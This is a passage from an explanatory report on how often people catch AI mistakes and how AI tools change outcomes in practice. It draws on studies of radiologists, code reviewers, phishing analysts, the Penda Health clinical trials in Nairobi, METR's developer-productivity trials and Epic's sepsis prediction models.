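The ranges in the third column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Most radiologists who received a list of five possibilities with a wrong first entry gave that entry as their answer, even though such a list resembles the way doctors normally reason and might be expected to encourage second thoughts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. Step-by-step reasoning may have given them something specific to disagree with.

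However, the formats weren't all wrong about the same cases. The step-by-step advice was wrong in only four of the 20, so the 30% depends heavily on how tempting those four mistakes were. The step-by-step group kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may also replace it with another wrong one, so rejecting the diagnosis isn't the same as catching the error.

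### Developers who check code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how well people check a coding agent. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automated checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

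Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, a catch rate of 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of the misses came from people who had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, so a manager who confirmed only that every change had received some review would have been satisfied with nearly all of this work. But only 40 of those efforts addressed a risk specific to the task. Of these, 35 produced evidence of the defect, participants recognised it in 30, and they fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added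 up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The more careful participants may have just been slower, but if time itself helps, an employer who presses for faster reviews will lower the catch rate.

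A second AI system can help with the checking, but a reviewer using it may find fewer mistakes than their separate results would suggest. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs containing planted problems, from needless duplication to serious bugs. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the problems, and ChatGPT's own reviews found 42% on average. If the two had worked independently, together they would have found roughly 70%, but developers who started from ChatGPT's review also found a median of 50% and saved no time. They kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has finished. The programs in the study were not written by AI. The model was GPT-4, so a current system would probably find more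 of the problems, but its users could still overlook the ones it missed.

Labels and highlights change where people look, but may not change what they catch. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-written. The participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone found them. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), which tested highlighting for doubtful parts of AI-written code, several participants took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. Highlighting also cannot mark lines that the AI left out.

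### Security analysts who check verdicts

The most direct evidence for security work is a trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal information or money). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each classified 25 emails. One group had no AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing it.

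The agent had made no mistakes on the selected emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and substituting a plausible justification. In each analyst's queue, the agent appeared to have judged one attack harmless and one harmless email an attack.

| Share of emails that analysts misjudged | Without AI | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the agent called harmless | 17% | 46% |
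| Harmless emails that the agent called attacks | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless emails that the agent called harmless | 35% | 14% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the attack. A wrong "attack" verdict made little difference, and the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. In the third row, correct verdicts spared analysts many false alarms.

Whether it is worth showing analysts the agent's verdict depends on how much a missed attack costs compared with a false alarm. Suppose the agent calls 1,000 emails harmless and is wrong about 50 of them, the error rate Bono told analysts to expect. At the rates in the table, showing the verdicts would prevent about 200 false alarms and cause about 14 extra missed attacks. An organisation would be worse off if a missed attack costs more than about 14 times as much as a false alarm.

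Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono supports this policy on the grounds that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. But the analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of the attacks. In the example, they would find 27 attacks by reading 1,000 emails, which could be well worth the time for some organisations.

There is little evidence on other security work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes an experiment with 40 participants but leaves it to future work, citing limited resources and ethics approval. An analyst can often judge a phishing email from the message, its links and its attachments. Checking an AI agent's search through several days of logs would take longer, and the trial does not show how often analysts would catch a mistake in such a search.

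Reviewers can also do damage by rejecting correct outputs, which a catch rate does not count. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Clinicians in a Kenyan field trial also ignored correct advice. Staff trained to be more suspicious may catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

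### Why catch rates change

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of visual targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training does not remove it.

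*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in criterion, in which observers require stronger evidence before they report a target. This is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally serious, but harmful when a miss is far more serious. The habit is also hard to change. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven remedies and only one improved detection. It used short bursts in which targets were common and observers learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

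A reviewer who reads hundreds of correct AI outputs for every wrong one faces a task similar to the one in those experiments, although the participants weren't looking for AI mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence of how quickly vigilance fades.

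The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on an AI's predictions under time pressure. Time pressure did not make wrong predictions overturn correct estimates more often, but when they did, the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

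Some AI outputs are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. Fluent, confident wording may also make mistakes harder to catch, although Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. In one experiment that Sánchez reviewed, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

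### Fewer errors, but more that get through

Since catch rates change, a more accurate system can let more errors through. Suppose a company replaces an AI system that errs in 10% of cases with one that errs in 5%, and that reviewers check the new system's work less carefully. Over 10,000 cases:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
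| Uncaught errors | 200 (2%) | 250 (2.5%) |

In this invented example, the laboratory error rate halves, but the number of uncaught errors rises by a quarter. People would have to catch 60% of the new system's errors to keep that number from rising. The example doesn't explain what could make the catch rate fall so far.

The low-prevalence effect alone probably would not cancel the benefit of making errors rarer. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold when targets became 50 times rarer, so the total number of misses still fell sharply. If the miss rate rises smoothly between those two points, making errors half as common would multiply the miss rate by about 1.3. The company's reviewers would then miss 26% of errors instead of 20%, but the share of all cases with an uncaught error would fall from 2% to 1.3%.

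The catch rate can also fall because developers remove the obvious errors first. Suppose the old system made 1,000 errors, including 800 obvious ones that reviewers always caught and 200 that they never caught. If the new system makes 500 fewer of the obvious errors, the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, but the same 200 errors get through.

To reach 50%, reviewers have to miss errors that they used to catch, or the new system has to make more errors that are hard to spot. Reviewers could reach it by skipping three outputs in every eight and checking the rest as carefully as before. That would save the company 3,750 checks and let through 150 errors that full checking would have caught. If a check costs $5, skipping pays off as long as an uncaught error costs less than $125, and the company would also have fewer caught errors to repair. Less checking may be the right decision for product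 descriptions on a shop's website, but it would almost certainly be wrong for drug doses.

### From planted errors to daily work

Experimenters plant errors far more often than most working systems make them. Half of the recommendations in one arm of the Qazi trial were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Frequent errors can put people on their guard. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the catch rate for silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the first results made them suspect a trap. Few people at work learn so quickly what they have missed, which could make their catch rates lower than those in the experiments.

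Other features of the experiments, however, make them likely to overstate how many mistakes go uncaught in real work. Nobody's health depended on the mammogram ratings, and one of the programmers said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would get more checking. A physician working from a written case cannot examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. In a hospital or a software company, somebody at a later step may also catch what the first reviewer missed. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to win the readers' trust. Its wrong suggestions came from researchers, who may have made them more or less tempting than a real system's mistakes.

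None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. Over that time, users might learn where a system tends to fail and check those places first, or they might see so few failures that they stop checking.

Measuring catch rates at realistic error frequencies would require reviewers to check far more cases. Researchers need about 100 errors to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Reviewers would encounter that many in 200 cases if half contained errors, but would need 10,000 cases if only 1% did. Checking 10,000 cases is impractical in a laboratory session, but a busy department that mixes planted errors into its live cases may be able to do it in a few weeks.

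## Randomised trials in clinics and software teams

A randomised field trial can measure how an AI system changes a workflow's results without separately estimating how often the AI makes mistakes, how often people catch them, and how much loss they cause. Researchers give the system to randomly chosen workers, or allow it on randomly chosen tasks, and compare outcomes with and without it. The comparison accounts for the mistakes people make without AI, the AI mistakes they catch or miss, and the time they spend checking. But such trials are slow, and the worst outcomes are often too rare to compare.

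### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients usually see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of medical training. In 2025, Penda tested AI Consult, clinical decision support software that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the officer may open, and red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

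Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to officers within each clinic. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introductory period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

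Errors were still common with the tool. It prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that physicians found such errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. These rates are uncertain because two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. But random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

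A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the written record. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a physician may count a question as missed when the officer asked it but did not write it down. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping. The AI graders GPT-4.1 and o3 found larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians did (12.7%). Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already been assessing the officers' notes, which could have led the officers to write notes that such models rate highly. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

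The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. For officers without access, AI Consult recorded its warnings without showing them. At first, visits ended with an unresolved red warning about as often in both groups. Penda then made the software faster, coached officers and told them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 13% afterwards. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark score could not have predicted this difference.

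Median visit time was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, preventing one treatment error took about 48 minutes of officers' time. In a later trial at the same clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the time spent on checking may be much lower.

### Treatment failure

The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The staff who telephoned patients and the physicians who judged the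 reported events did not know which officers had the tool.

The records improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the odds ratio for treatment plans was similar. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

When the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, which for events this rare means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The unadjusted ratio was 1.08, which means slightly more failures with the tool than in the control group.

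The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. At one clinic, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the tool's patients, the tool could look worse overall even if it helped everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

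| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. The adjusted ratio is the better guide because it accounts for differences between clinics, although it depends on a statistical model.

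The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the effect could be anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that this equals 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient, so at the central estimate each prevented failure would cost $8 in model fees. In an exploratory analysis, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the model's fee. The trial does not establish that the tool prevents failures, but its results are also consistent with a benefit that would easily justify the expense.

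### Why fewer errors may not change outcomes

Most of the errors physicians found probably did no lasting harm. If treatment errors were as common in the trial as in the earlier study, there were about 28 visits with an error for every treatment failure. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up even when the treatment is wrong.

Even if treatment errors caused every failure, and 13% fewer errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. That is a ratio of 0.87, well inside the trial's confidence interval. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. With their assumptions about clustering, a trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to detect the smaller fall reliably. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the trial does not show that preventing errors was useless.

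The benefit could also be smaller than this calculation assumes, because the errors a tool prevents may not be the ones that hurt patients. In the first study, errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%. A more complete history may make no difference to a patient who would have received the same medicine anyway.

Patient outcomes can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Patients may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they wanted. A clinic that judged its software by how many patients went elsewhere could encourage needless prescriptions.

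Three features of the trial may have made the tool look less useful than it would be elsewhere. Officers in both groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. Penda already audited its officers' work closely, which left less to improve. And the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had actively promoted it during the first study.

### Advice that officers did not follow

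Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%) and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those (716 minus 195), the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

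A correct alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Since 92% of alerts were already appropriate, a better model could raise that share by at most eight percentage points, but officers fully followed fewer than one in five alerts. Persuading officers to act on good alerts might therefore help patients more than improving the alerts.

Some of the officers' resistance to the tool was probably reasonable. The experts may have been too hard on them, because officers may have known things that were not in the record, such as that a patient could not afford a test. Officers in the first study asked for more suggestions that used locally available drugs. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

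The 92% also covers only the alerts that the tool raised, so it resembles precision and doesn't measure missed errors. The first study suggests that the tool missed many. Physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final response to the treatment plan was green, compared with 68% where it was red. AI Consult was a mediocre detector by that standard, yet officers who had it made fewer errors. A tool that misses many errors can still help people who would otherwise make a lot of them.

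Staff safety reports from the first study include a death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after consulting an officer who could not see the tool's red alerts. In the other group, an infant with low blood oxygen died although the tool had recommended oxygen. The officer may not have seen that warning, because red alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks. Reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. A test of the model alone would have counted its response to the infant's case as a success.

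### Experienced software developers

METR, which produced the time-horizon estimates, ran a similar trial in software, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

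The outcome was the time the developer spent on each task, including any changes after a colleague's review, so it included time spent finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

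Developers could choose not to use AI on tasks that allowed it, so it should not have slowed them down if they had known when it would help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

The result surprised many people, and there are several reasons to question it. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder and took 34% longer in the raw data, but the 19% figure adjusts for difficulty. Developers may also have done more than each task required when they had AI, since they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though Becker and colleagues found the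 evidence on this mixed.

The more important limitation is the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew the projects well. Becker and colleagues consider these likely causes of the slowdown and warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. METR's later study of maintainers similarly found that working code was often not ready to merge.

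The trial did not count the time colleagues spent reviewing the code, which can be substantial. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but firms' output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and more changes needed revision. The firms did not adopt the tools at random, so other changes could have contributed. Still, a company that measured only its programmers' time could miss much of the time spent checking their code.

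### The estimate in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
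| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

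Other methods give much larger figures, but with weaker support. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, possibly because AI makes it easy to complete tasks that were not worth much. METR (2026) also had a language model estimate how long tasks from seven staff members' Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, a soft upper bound on the true benefit according to the study.

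METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) compares two AI models, which avoids the problem of asking people to work without AI. Participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a pilot on a single task, and anyone can check the result by timing the script, so hidden mistakes may matter less than in ordinary software work. The study also does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

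None of these studies reliably measures how much current tools speed up experienced developers. AI probably saves them time now, and the 19% slowdown is best read as a result about early-2025 tools on large, familiar projects.

### A phishing agent that misses one attack in five

Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, described earlier, also compared whole workflows. In Microsoft's internal tests, the agent's precision and sensitivity were both about 80%, which is modest for a security product and means it misses one attack in five. But Bono calculated that in a queue where 20% of emails were attacks, analysts using an agent with that accuracy would find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without AI. About 83% of the gain came from not having to read emails the agent had judged harmless.

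The saving may come with more missed attacks. Analysts working alone found 79% of the attacks, while analyst and agent together found 70%. Adjusting for experience reduced the difference to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Bono interprets this as no loss of protection, but the reported p-value implies that the data are also compatible with a loss of around 15 points. A team that already reads every email would need to know which is closer to the truth, but a team without time to read most of its email could benefit either way.

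The analysts reviewed prepared evidence on a survey platform, and the trial measured their verdicts rather than break-ins or stolen money. It therefore can't show whether the agent reduces a company's losses.

### Rare harms and newer models

Trials of this size cannot rule out rare disasters. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the tool's group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and these numbers are too small for a useful comparison. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

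Across the two Penda studies, officers used the tool in about 25,000 visits, and reviewers attributed none of the reported harm to its advice. Even if no such harm went unreported, the true rate could still be as high as one in 8,400 visits. At that rate, nearly 50 patients would be harmed over Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The developer trials have a similar limitation, because they measured working time and would not have detected a security hole that somebody discovered a year later.

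Models also change faster than researchers can complete trials. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in 2026, when models much stronger than GPT-4o were available. A newer model might catch many of the errors that AI Consult missed. It might also write longer advice or raise more alerts, and officers who already disregarded much of the old model's advice might follow even less.

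## Records from deployed systems in hospitals, security teams and software projects

Records from everyday use cover far more cases than a randomised trial can enrol, and organisations keep collecting them after a trial would end. But hospitals, security teams and software companies keep these records to get their work done, so the errors they record are mostly ones that somebody noticed. Staff notice false alarms because they have to investigate them, but they may never learn of a missed case.

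### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to look for early signs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

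Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 at their own hospital, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians who responded every time a score passed the threshold would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next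 four hours.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from the definition rather than from a change in how well the model worked.

A sensitivity of 33% is also a poor guide to how many patients the misses harmed. Staff gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients whom the software missed. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged, all but 183 had also received antibiotics in time. So about one alert in 38 pointed to a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late, and the software flagged only about a fifth of all such patients. An alert could have helped these patients most, but neither the AUROC nor the sensitivity counts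 them separately.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this overlap with clinicians' judgement in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they included some scores from after clinicians had recognised the sepsis, and 0.47 when they excluded those scores. One likely reason is that the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and a test on past records would count this as a successful prediction even though the doctor would have learned nothing new from it.

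The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, and was lower in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These hospitals have the most to gain from good warnings.

### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

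In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it. To compare the sites, they chose an alert threshold for each one that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | AUROC | Threshold score | Precision | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
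|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

This time the results were consistent with the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the developer, had reported. The old version's AUROC at the same four sites was only 0.65 to 0.84. Precision roughly doubled, from 7–14% to 13–26%, but most alerts were still false.

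The differences between sites matter as much as the improvement. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were less precise than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as cases without a warning, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Staff may have recognised many of these patients on arrival, in which case the lack of a warning did little harm.

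*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result of an evaluation depends on what counts as one prediction. It covers 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Tufts used the standard version of the model, without local tuning, and ran it in shadow mode, so it scored live patients but staff did not see the scores.

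When the researchers counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score. The first method produces better results because it leaves out false alerts that patients with sepsis set off long before becoming ill. It also gives patients without sepsis less time to set off a false alert, since most go home within hours. Clinicians receive the alerts one at a time, so the second count is closer to the work they would have to do.

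Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare staff repeated interruptions. In the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute reduced the hourly AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert could mute a later correct one. A hospital's alert settings can therefore remove most of a model's value even when the model itself is unchanged.

A correct alert can also come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 surveyed clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the standard definition marked the onset of sepsis. At Emory, the model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before onset. The patients were different, and real cases are less clear than written ones, but an alert that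 counts as early by the standard definition may come hours after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment.

### When staff act on the alert

Once clinicians respond to a model's warnings, they change the outcomes researchers use to judge it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, the record contains an alert with no bad outcome after it.

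Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Staff treat all the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 deteriorations.

| | If nobody acted on alerts | After staff act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Precision in the records | 50% | 20% |
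| Sensitivity in the records | 83% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because the treatment worked. A hospital that relied on these records might replace a model that was preventing half of all deteriorations. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, this effect made precision look about 65% lower than it was.

They propose a correction:

**true precision = observed precision − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model / share of patients flagged)**

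In the example, the model lowers the rate of deterioration from 6% to 3% and flags 10% of patients, so its true precision is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50. To calculate this, a hospital has to know how many deteriorations the model prevented, which is usually what it wants to find out. Ansari and colleagues estimate this number from the effect of the treatment, but nobody can fully test the assumptions behind such an estimate. Their method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

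Sepsis data also have a bias in the opposite direction. The standard definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these, it helps the patient meet the definition, and the alert can then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small.

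The same definition leaves out some of the worst errors. If the model and the staff both miss a patient's sepsis, and nobody orders cultures and antibiotics, the patient does not count as a sepsis case, so the model's failure to alert is counted as correct. Shadow mode removes the model's influence on staff but does not solve this problem, because the diagnosis still depends on what the staff noticed.

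Death rates are also inconclusive. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares one health system before and after staff could see the Epic model's alerts. Inpatient mortality afterwards was 1.21%, versus an expected 1.82% without the model, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected. If the model caused these changes, it saved many lives.

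However, the reduction looks too large. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for about 46% of hospital deaths. If the share was similar here, sepsis deaths would have had to fall by more than 70% to lower total deaths by a third. The study's figures also work out to about 195 encounters a day before the change and 111 after it, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture. The later period lasted only four months, from August to December. The result is compatible with a real benefit but gives little idea of its size.

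### What security analysts call a false positive

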